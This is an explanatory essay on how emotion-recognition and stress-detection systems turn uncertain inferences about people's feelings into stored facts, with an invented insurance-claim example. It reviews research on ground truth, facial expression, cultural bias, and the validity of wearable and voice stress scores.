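# When automated systems treat inferred mental states as facts

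## What an inferred mental state is and how it comes to be treated as fact

An inferred mental state is a model's output about what a person feels, intends or believes, drawn from signals such as a voice, a face, a pulse or a typed message rather than from the person's own statement. Software that infers mental states now runs in call centres, cars, wearables and advertising, under names like emotion recognition, affective computing and stress detection. Other software may then act on the result by routing a call, ranking an applicant or stopping a payment. Unless it is designed to do so, this second piece of software cannot distinguish an inference about a person from an established fact.

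Take an invented case. A driver phones her motor insurer after a van has hit her parked car. She sounds tense. A voice model processes the call and outputs a high stress score, the claims system stores "high deception risk" in her file, and a payment rule holds the claim. Nobody at the insurer ever concluded that she was lying. The conclusion came together in five steps:

1. The signal is the sound on the line: her pitch, pace and pauses, plus traffic noise and whatever the phone network did to the audio.
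2. The voice model turns that sound into a score, which its vendor calls stress.
3. A threshold splits the scores in two. Someone picked the cut-off, and a call just above it now looks the same as a call far above it.
4. The claims system writes a stored label, "high deception risk". The subject has changed here. A number about stress has become a statement about honesty, and no new measurement took place in between.
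5. The payment rule searches for the label and holds every claim that carries it.

The voice model is the upstream system because it makes the inference. The claims system and the payment rule are downstream systems because they take the inference as input and decide or recommend something. A handoff is any point where one system passes its output to another, with or without the output's uncertainty and source. In this case, the claims system drops both when it writes the label. The payment rule cannot give a doubtful label less weight, because nothing in the file marks it as doubtful.

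### Some terms from testing

The polygraph, or lie detector, is an older version of the same chain, and much of the useful vocabulary comes from attempts to test it. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test does not flag. Moving the threshold raises one and lowers the other, which is why *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review by the National Research Council, calls thresholds "policy choices". The review describes a fairly good hypothetical test with two possible cut-offs. The lenient cut-off catches 50% of liars and wrongly flags 12% of truthful people, while the strict one catches 88% and wrongly flags 50%. A vendor who advertises only the 88% omits the fact that the same cut-off wrongly flags half of the honest callers.

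The likelihood ratio combines the two figures by dividing the rate of flags when the condition is present by the rate when it is absent. Here it is about 4 at the lenient cut-off and under 2 at the suspicious one.

How likely a flagged person is to have the condition also depends on the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the people screened. The National Research Council imagined a test that catches 80% of deceivers. If half of 10,000 criminal suspects are guilty, the test flags 4,800 people, 4,000 of them guilty. If ten of 10,000 government employees are spies, it flags about 1,606 people, 8 of them spies. Insurance fraud is surely more common than espionage, but an insurer that scores every caller is still screening mostly honest people.

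A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its predictions turn out true. If a calibrated model gives each of a thousand calls a 0.7 probability of having some property, about 700 of them should have it. That property depends on the ground truth, the value that people treat as correct when they train, test or use the model. If listeners labelled the training calls "stressed" or "not stressed", a calibrated 0.7 means a 70% chance that a listener would label the call "stressed". It does not mean a 70% chance that the caller felt stressed, much less that she lied.

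Test-retest reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result for the same person when repeated under similar conditions. It is often confused with construct validity, which is the degree to which a measure captures the thing it is named after. A bathroom scale can be reliable but have no validity as a measure of honesty. According to the National Research Council, a polygraph can be valid only if lying produces psychological arousal, arousal produces a bodily response, and the instrument detects that response. A voice product that infers deception from stress depends on a similar chain of links.

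### Three different mistakes

The model may be wrong that the claimant is tense. She may just have a cold or be shouting over traffic. Prégent (2026) argues in *Emotional privacy*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy, that emotion recognition aims to detect emotional states but actually detects emotional expressions, which also have physical causes and social motives. In *Errors in Detecting Lies*, the psychologist Paul Ekman describes truthful people who habitually speak in a roundabout way, pause a lot or show signs of fear whatever they feel. A handler who knows such a customer can allow for these habits, but a model with no earlier recordings of her has no baseline for comparison.

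The score can also be right when the label is wrong. The claimant may really be tense, but because she needs the car for work and is afraid the insurer won't pay, not because she is lying. Ekman calls this the Othello error, after the husband in Shakespeare's play who takes his wife's fear for proof of betrayal. The fear of being disbelieved looks the same as the fear of being caught, so detecting the emotion does not reveal its cause. The National Research Council came to a similar view from physiology, finding that the states that often go with deception also arise without it. It pointed to evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups, and truthful people whom others already believe guilty, may show the responses that examiners expect of liars. A more accurate stress model would not prevent this error, because the mistake lies in inferring deception from stress.

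An inference that was correct when the model made it can also become outdated. Psychologists discuss emotions as temporary states, as Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga note in *EU law and emotion data* (2023), but a database field keeps its value until someone changes it. When the claimant calmly reports a cracked windscreen six months after the collision, the old label is still there. Its wording adds to the problem, because "high deception risk" reads like a description of her rather than of one phone call.

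Prégent deliberately sets aside present-day inaccuracy and asks what would follow if emotion recognition worked as intended. At the insurer, even a flawless stress detector could not tell fear from guilt, and it would leave outdated labels behind just as a poor one does. A buyer who asks only how accurate the voice model is would miss both problems.

### Nobody can look up the answer

Many models predict outcomes that nobody knows yet. A lender that uses a credit model to forecast default, for example, finds out in a year or two whether the forecast was right. But an insurer that scores a claimant's stress never learns how tense the claimant was, so it can't check the score in the same way.

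Jacobs and Wallach (2019) describe the general problem in *Measurement and Fairness*. Height is a simple case, because individual readings may be off but the average of many unbiased readings converges on the person's height. Socioeconomic status can't be measured directly, so a researcher has to choose stand-ins, such as income or education, and assume some link between them and socioeconomic status. Stress and honesty also have to be inferred from stand-ins. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms discussed in the literature on algorithmic fairness come from mismatches between a concept and its stand-in, and that people who treat the two as the same have trouble noticing the mismatch.

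Deception is sometimes an exception, because evidence such as camera footage of the van might turn up. But footage shows whether the claimant's account was true, not whether she believed it, and investigators might not look for it if the claim is small. They may also use the flag to choose which claims to check. If they examine only flagged claims and the insurer pays the rest, fraud among the unflagged claims is never counted, and the model looks better than it is.

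The standard for a correct inference can also change after the result is known. The National Research Council describes polygraph screening at the US Department of Energy, where 85 of the first 2,000 people tested showed a "significant response" and then admitted to minor security lapses. Officials said the programme was meant to detect serious breaches, so all 85 would be false alarms, assuming none of them was hiding something bigger. Examiners nevertheless seemed to count such admissions as correct detections. Yet almost everyone with a security clearance has reportedly committed some small infraction, so hard questioning of the people who passed might have produced many confessions too. An insurer could make the same mistake if the claimant admitted under questioning that one scratch was there before the incident with the van, and the insurer counted that as proof that the voice model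 was right.

Asking her how she felt would not necessarily settle the question. *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations* (2026) reports that researchers often use self-reports as ground truth for emotion data, but that people differ in how well they identify and name their feelings, and that a state such as sadness masked by anger fits badly into a predefined scale. Self-reports also diverge from what other people perceive. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, found that models trained on observers' labels could not predict how activated, roughly how worked up, speakers said they were. People may also have a motive to misreport. Jacobs and Wallach cite a finding that people overstate even their height on dating sites, and a claimant whose payment depends on her answer has a stronger reason to distort it.

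*Critical Insights about Robots for Mental Wellbeing* (2025) argues that mental wellbeing has no single ground truth on which the person and a doctor would both agree. It prefers the more modest term "gold standard", which in affective computing usually means labels from several annotators. Adding annotators helps only up to a point. Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, gives the example of a text that two people label "confused", two "disappointed" and one "neutral". These five votes cannot show whether more votes would reveal a clear favourite or whether readers would stay split however many of them voted, in which case there is no single label to recover. A model may still output "confused" with high confidence, and improving its calibration would not settle whether a single label exists.

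Inoshita concludes that the person who has an emotion should have the last word on what it means. This is a rule of procedure and does not assume that people are infallible about themselves. It depends on an explicit moral premise that nobody should treat a system's output as authoritative about something the system cannot recover. The paper leaves for later work the question of how often high confidence and split labels coincide in real data. In a claims office, the rule would give the claimant the last word on whether she was frightened, but not on whether the van hit her car.

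### Claims handlers read people too

Defenders of the voice model can rightly say that claims handlers and loan officers have always judged people by their manner, and that they do it badly. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview* cites a meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo in which 24,483 people told lies from truths correctly 54% of the time. They caught 47% of the lies and believed 61% of the truths. This gives a person's verdict of "liar" a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, so it should barely change anyone's opinion. Experience doesn't seem to help. Police officers, judges and psychiatrists do no better than novices, according to *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection*.

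Professionals also disagree with one another more than their managers suppose. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a review of the book *Noise* by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, describes an audit at an insurance company. The median difference was 43% between claims adjusters' payouts on identical claims and 55% between underwriters' prices for identical policies. Executives across several industries had guessed that expert judgements in general would differ by about 10%. The same expert's judgement can even vary from one day to the next.

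Human judgement is a weak baseline, and Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga grant that a human observer may cause similar problems. But a handler who hears tension can ask what is wrong, while the payment rule has no step for asking. Ekman writes that when a suspect conceals anger, only further questioning can show whether it comes from being wrongly suspected.

Scale also matters, because a handler who distrusts nervous people harms only the callers who reach that desk, while a voice model repeats its mistake on every call. If several insurers buy the same model, a caller it misreads may meet the same mistake at each of them. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested this kind of worry on fairness benchmarks and found that shared training data reliably made the same individuals lose out across decision-makers, though results for shared foundation models (large general models that developers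 adapt to many tasks) were mixed. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that when many decision-makers adopt one algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that a shared algorithm raises the risk of systemic exclusion, and finds the objection about lost information more compelling. That objection also seems the safer one to apply to voice scores, because the same flag in three insurers' files looks like three independent opinions when it comes from one model.

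Numbers and labels also leave out doubt that a person would express. A handler who says "something felt off" lets a colleague know how little they have to go on, which is lost in a label like "high deception risk". People are normally reluctant to accuse others of lying, but von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, found that accusations rose when a lie-detection algorithm was available. Only 31% of participants asked for its advice, but most of those who did followed it. The algorithm was more accurate than people, so some of the extra accusations were presumably deserved. But the hesitation that ordinarily protects honest people weakened, and there is no such hesitation when a rule decides payment automatically.

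Copying is the least visible change. A handler's hunch mostly stays in the handler's head, but a database field can be copied to a fraud register, to renewal pricing or to a partner company. The copy often lacks provenance, the record of where the data came from, how it was made and what has happened to it since.

One advantage of automation is that an unchanged model can give the same recording the same score each time, which the adjusters in the audit could not have promised. This improves only reliability, and the National Research Council stresses that a reliable test has little use unless it is also valid. Auditability seems the better argument. An insurer can rerun a thousand stored calls with a different threshold and see whose claims it would have held, which is impossible with a person's hunches. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga add that emotion data could even reveal human biases.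 Ekman observes of human lie-catchers that a falsely accused person can better challenge a judgement when its basis is explicit. But all of this depends on the insurer having kept the recording, the score, the model version and the threshold. If the file holds only the words "high deception risk", an auditor would learn more from a handler who remembers the call.

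## Checking whether emotion recognition measures emotion

Vendors of emotion recognition software usually quote an accuracy figure, such as 88%. This figure measures how often the software's output agrees with a set of labels, so a buyer or auditor needs to know where the labels came from to interpret it.

1. Who supplied the training labels? Actors or volunteers may have posed an emotion on request, in which case the label is just the instruction they received. Observers may have labelled what they saw, heard or read. Or the people in the recordings may have reported their own feelings.
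2. What did the test compare? Developers often test a model against the same kind of labels they trained it on. A model that learned from observers then gets credit for agreeing with observers, and nobody checks it against the people they observed.
3. In what setting? A well-lit portrait is an easier case than a phone call from the side of a road.
4. For whom? An average can hide poor results for people of a particular culture, race, age or disability, especially if few of them took part.

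*Real-Time Emotion Recognition Performance of Mobile Devices* tested software that used an Apple device's face-tracking sensors. Researchers told volunteers which emotion to display and treated that instruction as the correct answer. The software matched it 68% of the time, while three human raters averaged 59%. This is a reasonable test of whether software can recognise a requested expression, but a volunteer who scowls on request need not be angry. *Overconfident, but angry at least* cites a similar result for FaceReader, a commercial program that recognised 88% of the expressions in two standard picture sets, compared with 85% for people.

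*The emotion–facial expression link* (Tcherkassof and Dupré, 2020) used 232 videos of people reacting spontaneously during a task meant to arouse emotion. It compared what those people said they felt with the judgements of 1,383 viewers and of Affdex, an automatic classifier. The viewers and the software both had low accuracy.

### How a model can score 94% and miss what callers feel

Suppose an insurer records 100 calls and has three listeners mark each one as angry or not angry, by majority vote. A model that learned from other calls, labelled the same way, gives these results:

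| Model's output | Listeners heard anger | Listeners heard no anger |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 27 | 3 |
| Not angry | 3 | 67 |

The model agrees with the listeners on 94 calls (27 + 67), so the vendor can advertise 94% accuracy. But the insurer also asked the callers, right after they hung up, whether they had been angry. Here are the same outputs set against their answers:

| Model's output | Caller reported anger | Caller reported no anger |
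|---|---|---|
| Angry | 10 | 20 |
| Not angry | 10 | 60 |

The model's agreement with callers' own reports drops to 70 of 100 calls. It flagged half of the 20 callers who said they were angry and a quarter of the 80 who said they were not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. Two thirds of the callers it flagged had said they were not angry. A program that labeled every call "not angry" would have agreed with 80 callers, ten more than the model did.

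More training on listeners' labels would not help. Suppose the listeners' labels matched only 70 of the callers, because some people sound annoyed on a bad line and others stay polite when they are furious. A system that copied the listeners perfectly would score 100% in the first table but only 70% in the second.

The second table is also an imperfect standard, since some of the 30 mismatches may be the callers' errors. But an "angry" label in a customer's file is a claim about the customer, and the first table contains no evidence from customers.

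### Observers agree with one another more than with the person

Real tests show the same gap. El-Tawil and colleagues trained models on observers' labels of podcast speech, then tested them on monologues whose speakers had rated their own state right afterwards. They measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, described the emotions of people working with a robot. The researchers scored how close in meaning its descriptions were to those of human annotators and, in a second study, to the users' own reports.

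In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) collected 7,200 social media posts from the people who wrote them and asked three readers to work out the emotion in each of 1,440 of them. The readers' F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a reader misses an emotion or names one wrongly.

| Test | Score against observers | Score against the person |
|---|---|---|
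| El-Tawil and colleagues: calm or excited, from audio | .48 | .03 |
| El-Tawil and colleagues: negative or positive, from transcripts | .62 | .32 |
| *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*: model's descriptions | .86 | .69 |
| Bagdon and colleagues: human readers | .57 | .47 |

The scales differ, so scores can be compared only within a row. In the robot experiment, users described their feelings after the task, so faulty memory may explain part of the drop.

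The first row is a problem for voice products, because the sound of speech is the main source of information about activation, the calm-to-excited dimension, and a stress detector presumably depends heavily on activation. The human observers did no better than the model, since their labels showed no agreement with the speakers' activation ratings (−.04). On a set of acted conversations, the same audio model reached .53 against the actors' self-reports. El-Tawil and colleagues think the difference arose because the actors rated themselves later, while re-watching the recordings, which put them partly in the position of observers.

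Adding annotators barely narrows the gap between readers' labels and the author's own. In the social media data, a majority vote of three readers scored .48 against the author's label, compared with .47 for a single reader. On joyful posts, readers agreed with one another at .82 and with authors at .58. Bagdon and colleagues also asked authors to distinguish the emotion they felt during an event from the one they expressed in the post. The readers' scores measure agreement with the expressed emotion, so a reader who labeled a post correctly could still be wrong about what its author felt.

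Language models can identify writers' emotions from text better than human readers do and still do poorly. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, had 123 people label 729 of their own posts with 27 emotions or "neutral". Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached an average F1 of .40, while human annotators scored around .30. The models also agreed with one another more consistently than the humans did. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) similarly found that eight language models agreed on an emotion 59% to 69% of the time, depending on the dataset. An auditor should therefore not treat a second model's agreement as confirmation, because both models may have learned the same habits from human observers.

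A model can agree with experts about the emotion in a face without measuring what anyone felt. In *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 2,500 portraits that four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions. On the five emotions that the experts agreed about most, the models' average agreement with an individual expert was .553, compared with .468 between two experts. These figures are weighted kappas, which discount chance agreement and penalise large disagreements more than small ones. Over all 40 emotions, the experts agreed at only .20. Image generators had made the portraits, so nobody in them had felt anything, and Hallmen and colleagues state that the ratings record what observers perceive.

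Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) report in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* that six language models averaged 81% on five emotional intelligence tests, compared with 56% for people in the original validation studies. A model can earn that score by knowing how emotions generally work, without reading any particular person. On a benchmark in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026), scores ranged from 43% to 61% for apparent emotion and from 24% to 51% for hidden emotion.

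Overall averages can also hide which emotions a model gets wrong. In *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone*, the best of three Gemini models identified 85% of positive gestures, compared with 76% for people. For negative gestures, which would matter most to a complaints department, the models identified 51% to 59%, compared with 77% for people.

### The dispute over faces

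Psychologists have long disagreed about whether a face can reveal an emotion at all. Paul Ekman and others in the basic-emotion tradition hold that anger, fear and a few other emotions each have a typical facial configuration, such as furrowed brows, wide eyes and tight lips for anger. They expect real expressions to vary around these prototypes, and they attribute larger departures to other processes, such as social rules about what to show or a deliberate effort to hide a feeling.

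Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, set out to test a cruder belief that they call the common view. On this view each emotion has its own facial configuration, so an onlooker can work back from the face to the feeling. They found it in posters for preschool children, in courtrooms and in the product description of Microsoft's emotion software, which promised to detect eight emotional states from video. To justify such an inference, they argue, a facial movement has to meet four criteria:

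- Reliability: people make the movement when they have the emotion. This is close to what testers call sensitivity, and is different from test-retest reliability.
- Specificity: people seldom make the movement when they do not have the emotion.
- Generalisability: both findings hold across situations and populations.
- Validity: the person really is in the emotional state. Studies almost never address this, because every available measure of the state depends on somebody's judgement.

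To assess reliability, the review drew on an analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, people made the predicted face in 19% of emotional episodes, ranging from 15% to 25% depending on the emotion. The average correlation between the intensity of the expression and a measure of the emotion was .32. In an earlier version of the analysis, results were above chance for every emotion except fear.

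Specificity is the bigger gap, because most studies did not report how often the same face appears without the emotion. Suppose angry people scowl 19% of the time. If other people scowl 5% of the time, a scowl is some evidence of anger, with a likelihood ratio of about 4. If other people scowl 15% of the time, because they are concentrating, confused or squinting at a screen, the ratio is only about 1.3. A vendor who does not know how often people scowl when they are not angry cannot tell how strongly a scowl indicates anger.

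In two field studies of judo cited in the review, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 winning fighters produced a "Duchenne" smile. This smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, is supposed to be the sign of real happiness. Whether a fighter was interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighter's reported happiness did.

People come much closer to the textbook faces when researchers ask them to pose, which helps explain why software can do well on posed pictures and badly on spontaneous video. But *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios and found moderate reliability and specificity for only three of 13 emotions: fear, happiness and surprise.

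In a further meta-analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found that the average co-occurrence of an emotion and its predicted face was .13 when they counted only full expressions and .23 when they included partial ones. The correlation between the intensity of the emotion and that of the facial expression was .30. They concluded that the six classic emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted faces. Barrett and colleagues took their figures of 19% and .32 from earlier work by the same two researchers, so the new results are not independent support for them.

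A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), reached the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It points out that the association is 1.5 times the average effect size in social psychology and larger than 76% of the meta-analytic effects reported in social and personality psychology. It also objects that the meta-analysis left studies of "amusement" out of its main results for happiness, along with designs that follow the same person over time, and argues that including them would have made the effects larger.

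Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. A correlation of .30 means that the intensity of the emotion accounts for about 9% of the variation in the intensity of the facial expression. That is good evidence that faces and feelings are connected, which is the claim the reply defends, but a poor basis for deciding what one applicant feels from one video. *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, a forum review of the dispute, likewise argues that Barrett and Ekman disagree much less than they seem to think. The objection about excluded designs matters in practice, since a system that has earlier recordings of a person might do better than one without them.

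The psychologist Dacher Keltner, who had co-written a rebuttal to a newspaper essay by Barrett, later helped test the opposing view on a large scale. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) argue that the search for six prototypes was too narrow. They collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching 2,185 short videos, along with the viewers' reports of what they felt. When they averaged the facial expressions of everyone who had watched a video, they could predict the average reported feeling with a correlation of .70 in the United States and .80 in Japan.

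With a single recording, the correlation fell to .26 in the United States and .14 in Japan. Even these figures describe how well one person's face predicts what viewers in general felt, because the researchers compared each prediction with other participants' reports. They also told participants to use their faces expressively, after some people in pilot studies said they had held back. Several of the researchers work for Hume AI, which has a commercial interest in the result. Still, the contrast between .70 and .26 gives a buyer much better support for using such software to find out whether an audience laughed at a film than for putting an emotion in one person's file.

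### Culture, race, age and disability

Some cultural differences are in how intensely people express an emotion. Cowen and colleagues found that Japanese participants showed joy, disgust and some other emotions much less intensely than participants in North America and Europe. A model trained on data from one country did worse in another, but most of the gap disappeared once the researchers rescaled intensity within each country. A product with one fixed intensity threshold would miss emotions in many Japanese viewers who felt the same as Americans. The Japanese sample had only 61 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

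In other cases, people attach different meanings to the same face. Barrett and colleagues describe research in which Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpreted the wide-eyed, gasping face, the textbook sign of fear, as a threat. Rescaling would not correct this difference. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of northern Tanzania. Both findings are about how people interpret faces, but in their 2019 review, Barrett and colleagues could not find any study that had systematically measured spontaneous facial movements during emotion in a small, remote society.

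Li and colleagues compared annotators who shared a post author's race, age and gender with annotators who differed on at least two of these traits. The first group scored .32 against the author's own labels and the second .28. The difference was statistically significant, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of race or any other single trait. Although this result concerns human readers, it can also affect software, because a company that hires annotators from one group trains its model on that group's misreadings of everyone else. Telling the language models about the author's background improved their answers only marginally.

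An auditor can test for such effects directly. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) gives language models a sentence and a description of a person, then compares the emotion each model names with the one the writer reported. If changing only the description changes the answer, the model is drawing on a stereotype, which may not fit the customer.

There is less evidence about people with disabilities. Apart from people blind from birth, the studies of facial movement that Barrett and colleagues reviewed involved healthy adults and children. Facial paralysis and Parkinson's disease change how a face moves, and a stroke can change how a voice sounds, so results from healthy volunteers may not apply to people with these conditions. A vendor with no results for such users should say so, and a buyer should offer these users an alternative to the system.

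### What better models can fix

Some apparent failures come from bad testing. In the portrait benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no better than chance when the prompt required exactly 25 emotions for every face, but .43 with a different prompt. The models should also improve with more data from neglected groups and separate calibration for each culture.

In *Context Reconsidered*, Serena Williams's expression in a close-up takes on a different emotional meaning once the viewer learns that she has just beaten her sister at the US Open. Bagdon and colleagues found that readers needed to understand the event behind a post to reconstruct its emotion accurately. El-Tawil and colleagues used a language model to rate how much statements in monologues mattered to the speaker. Predictions of positive or negative feeling reached .8 for the most significant statements and fell to nearly zero for trivial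 ones. People may show more of their feelings when they talk about something important to them.

No model can recover information that is missing from its input. Suppose that, among callers who sound a certain way and describe the same accident, 60% are angry and 40% are not. The best possible guess for all of them is "angry", and it is wrong for 40%. More recordings, however many, would only make the estimate of 60% more precise. That would be useful, because the model could then output a calibrated 0.6 instead of a confident label, but it still could not identify which callers were angry without new information, such as each caller's own answer to a question.

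Making models larger has not solved the problem on its own so far. In *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), no language model without extra training exceeded 40% accuracy at identifying the emotions people had disclosed. GPT-4o did about as well as some far smaller models of an older type. Newer models may score higher, but confirming that would require a new test against self-reports.

Context also lets a model guess what someone feels from how people usually react. If a model is told that a van has hit a woman's parked car, it can guess that she is upset without hearing her voice, and it would guess the same about nearly anyone. The guess will often be right, but it will be wrong about people who react differently.

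A simple control shows whether the face or voice improves a system's predictions. Bagdon and colleagues retrained their model with the pictures shuffled, so that each post came with somebody else's image. The score went from .51 to .50, so the model was getting almost nothing from the pictures. An insurer could run the same check by pairing each caller's case notes with another caller's voice. If the predictions are just as good, the voice recordings aren't improving them and the company has no reason to collect them.

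### When the reading is correct

A system that passes all these tests could still do harm. Prégent's concern about emotional privacy applies most strongly to a system that works. People often have good reasons to keep a feeling to themselves, and the hidden-emotion benchmark measures how well a model can detect it anyway. As scores rise, people have less control over what they disclose.

If the model correctly detects that a claimant is frightened about losing her car, the insurer might pass her to a patient handler. It might also make her a low offer, reasoning that frightened people settle quickly. The model is equally accurate in both cases, so whoever approves it has to decide separately which uses of its output to allow.

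## Checking stress readings and the step from stress to lying

The insurer that stored "high deception risk" in the driver's file relied on two inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is from a signal, such as voice or pulse, to stress, and the second is from stress to lying.

The word "stress" also has two meanings. Physiological stress is a state of the body, with a faster heartbeat, sweatier skin and tighter muscles. Felt stress is what people mean when they say they are stressed. The two often occur together, but a sensor can only detect physiological stress, and someone who reads "stress: high" in a file will probably think of the feeling.

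### What a pulse and a voice respond to

Heart-rate variability measures how much the gaps between heartbeats differ in length. When the body prepares for effort or danger, the heart usually speeds up and the gaps become more even. A watch can turn these changes into a stress score, but *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) points out that pleasant excitement can produce them too. The paper cites research in which Garmin watches recorded higher heart rates and stress scores after a vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects. Eiko Fried, a member of the team, says in Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?* that a person with a raised heartbeat could be "afraid or excited, stressed or sexually aroused".

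Physiological stress changes the voice because it affects breathing and fine muscle control, which speaking requires. In *Acoustic and prosodic speech features reflect physiological stress*, Kappen, Vanhollebeke and colleagues (2024) gave the same volunteers two unpleasant tasks on different days, each with a milder version for comparison. One task combined hard mental arithmetic with unflattering comparisons to other people. The other was a computer game in which the volunteer was left out. After each task, the volunteers described a screenshot of it aloud.

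The arithmetic raised people's self-reported stress and skin conductance responses, a measure of sweating, and worsened their mood. Their pitch rose by about half a standard deviation, their speech sped up by about one standard deviation, and their jitter, the small irregularity in vocal fold vibration, fell. Being left out of the game also worsened people's mood, but it did not significantly raise their self-reported stress or skin conductance responses, or significantly change any of the speech features.

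This is good evidence that speech carries information about physiological stress. It also suggests that a stress detector could give a normal reading for a caller who is miserable but not physically tense. The researchers had a calmer recording of the same person for comparison, which the driver's insurer lacks. Kappen and colleagues want to see tests with free conversation and background noise.

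### Three months of Garmin watches

Siepe and colleagues gave students in the Netherlands a Garmin VivoSmart 4 to wear for 85 days. Four times a day, a phone app asked the students to rate the statement "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7. Every three minutes, the watch produced a stress score from 0 to 100, which a proprietary algorithm calculated from heart rate, heart-rate variability and activity. The researchers averaged the watch's scores from the half hour around each question and compared the averages with the students' answers. The study covered 781 students, and 730 had enough data for the stress analysis.

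The standardised association between felt stress and the watch's score was 0.026, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.019 to 0.033. This figure compares each student with their own average, unlike a plain correlation across everyone's data. When a student's felt stress was one standard deviation higher than usual, the watch's score was 0.026 standard deviations higher. A value near 1 would mean the two moved together almost perfectly.

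Each extra point of felt stress went with an extra 0.49 points on the watch's 100-point scale. By that estimate, a student's score would rise by about 3 points if they went from "not at all" stressed to "very much" stressed. At the same level of felt stress, evening scores were about 23 points higher than morning scores. If an employer compared a night worker's readings with a day worker's, most of the difference might therefore come from the time of day.

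The association also varied from person to person. If that variation follows the bell curve the researchers' model assumes, about a third of the students tended to get lower scores from the watch when they felt more stressed.

The students' answers may be part of the problem. They rated their stress at only 2.4 out of 7 on average, which left little variation to detect, and a single question is a crude measure of something as broad as stress. But careless answers and loose straps would presumably have weakened the sleep results too, and the students' ratings of how well they had slept had an association of 0.26 with the hours of sleep that the watches recorded, ten times the figure for stress. The figure for tiredness was 0.08, in the expected direction. The choice of time window does not explain the result either, since the researchers tried 15 combinations of length and timing and the association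 never rose above 0.67 points per point of felt stress.

The scores also cluster at exactly 25, the top of the range that Garmin treats as a resting state. Siepe and colleagues speculate that Garmin may want to avoid telling users too often that they are stressed. If so, a downstream system that counts every score above 25 as stress is treating a decision about customer satisfaction as a physiological finding.

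In a laboratory study, *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements*, Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues (2025) had 60 people wear the same model of Garmin watch and a chest strap that recorded the heart's electrical activity while they rested and then did mentally stressful tasks. Garmin's stress score differed significantly between the two conditions and correlated with the chest strap's readings, so the watch was detecting a real bodily response. But the score had only marginal value for predicting how stressed people said they felt, and heart rate alone predicted this better. The problem seems to be mostly that bodily responses are a weak guide to how stressed people feel, which a better sensor would not change.

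Siepe and colleagues note that the score might still help to predict later health problems because it contains information that people's own reports do not. The objection is to calling it "stress". A reading of "stress: 78" from a watch gives a system some information about the wearer's heart, but anyone who wants to know how the wearer feels still has to ask. Fried doubts that researchers should even call such data "objective".

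### A voice test that did not repeat

In August 2021, the health insurer Cigna launched the StressWaves Test, which was meant to measure stress from 90 seconds of speech (Cigna, 2021). Cigna said that the test's developer, Ellipsis Health, had drawn on more than 150,000 minutes of speech from over 15,000 adults, and that the test did not need an earlier recording of the user as a baseline. Employers could use the test to monitor their workers' stress, according to COVER Magazine's *Cigna unveils AI stress test*.

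Yawer, Liss and Berisha (2023) independently tested an AI stress-assessment tool in *Reliability and validity of a widely-available AI tool for assessment of stress*. They had 60 people take the test twice within ten minutes, in a quiet room with the same headset, and fill in the Perceived Stress Scale, a standard ten-question survey. They measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 when each person gets the same score both times and about 0 when one person's two scores are no more alike than scores from two different people. The researchers expected an ICC of at least 0.75, given the tool's claimed "clinical grade" performance, and would have accepted 0.5. The ICC was −0.106, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

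The voice test's correlation with the questionnaire was 0.20, which was not statistically significant. A study of this size could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.33 or more, so a weak relationship may exist. The questionnaire also asks about the past month, while a voice test might pick up stress that lasts only minutes. But that difference cannot explain why people's two voice test scores, taken ten minutes apart, were unrelated. Nearly all the participants answered a different prompt the second time, which may have changed how they spoke. However, Cigna also let users of its test choose a different prompt, and it interpreted their results as information about their day-to-day lives.

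Poor repeatability limits how strongly a test can correlate with any other measure. In classical test theory, the correlation between two measures cannot be higher than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a voice test has a reliability of 0.5 and a questionnaire has 0.8, the highest correlation to expect is √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.63, even if both measure exactly the same thing. This maximum approaches zero as the voice test's reliability does.

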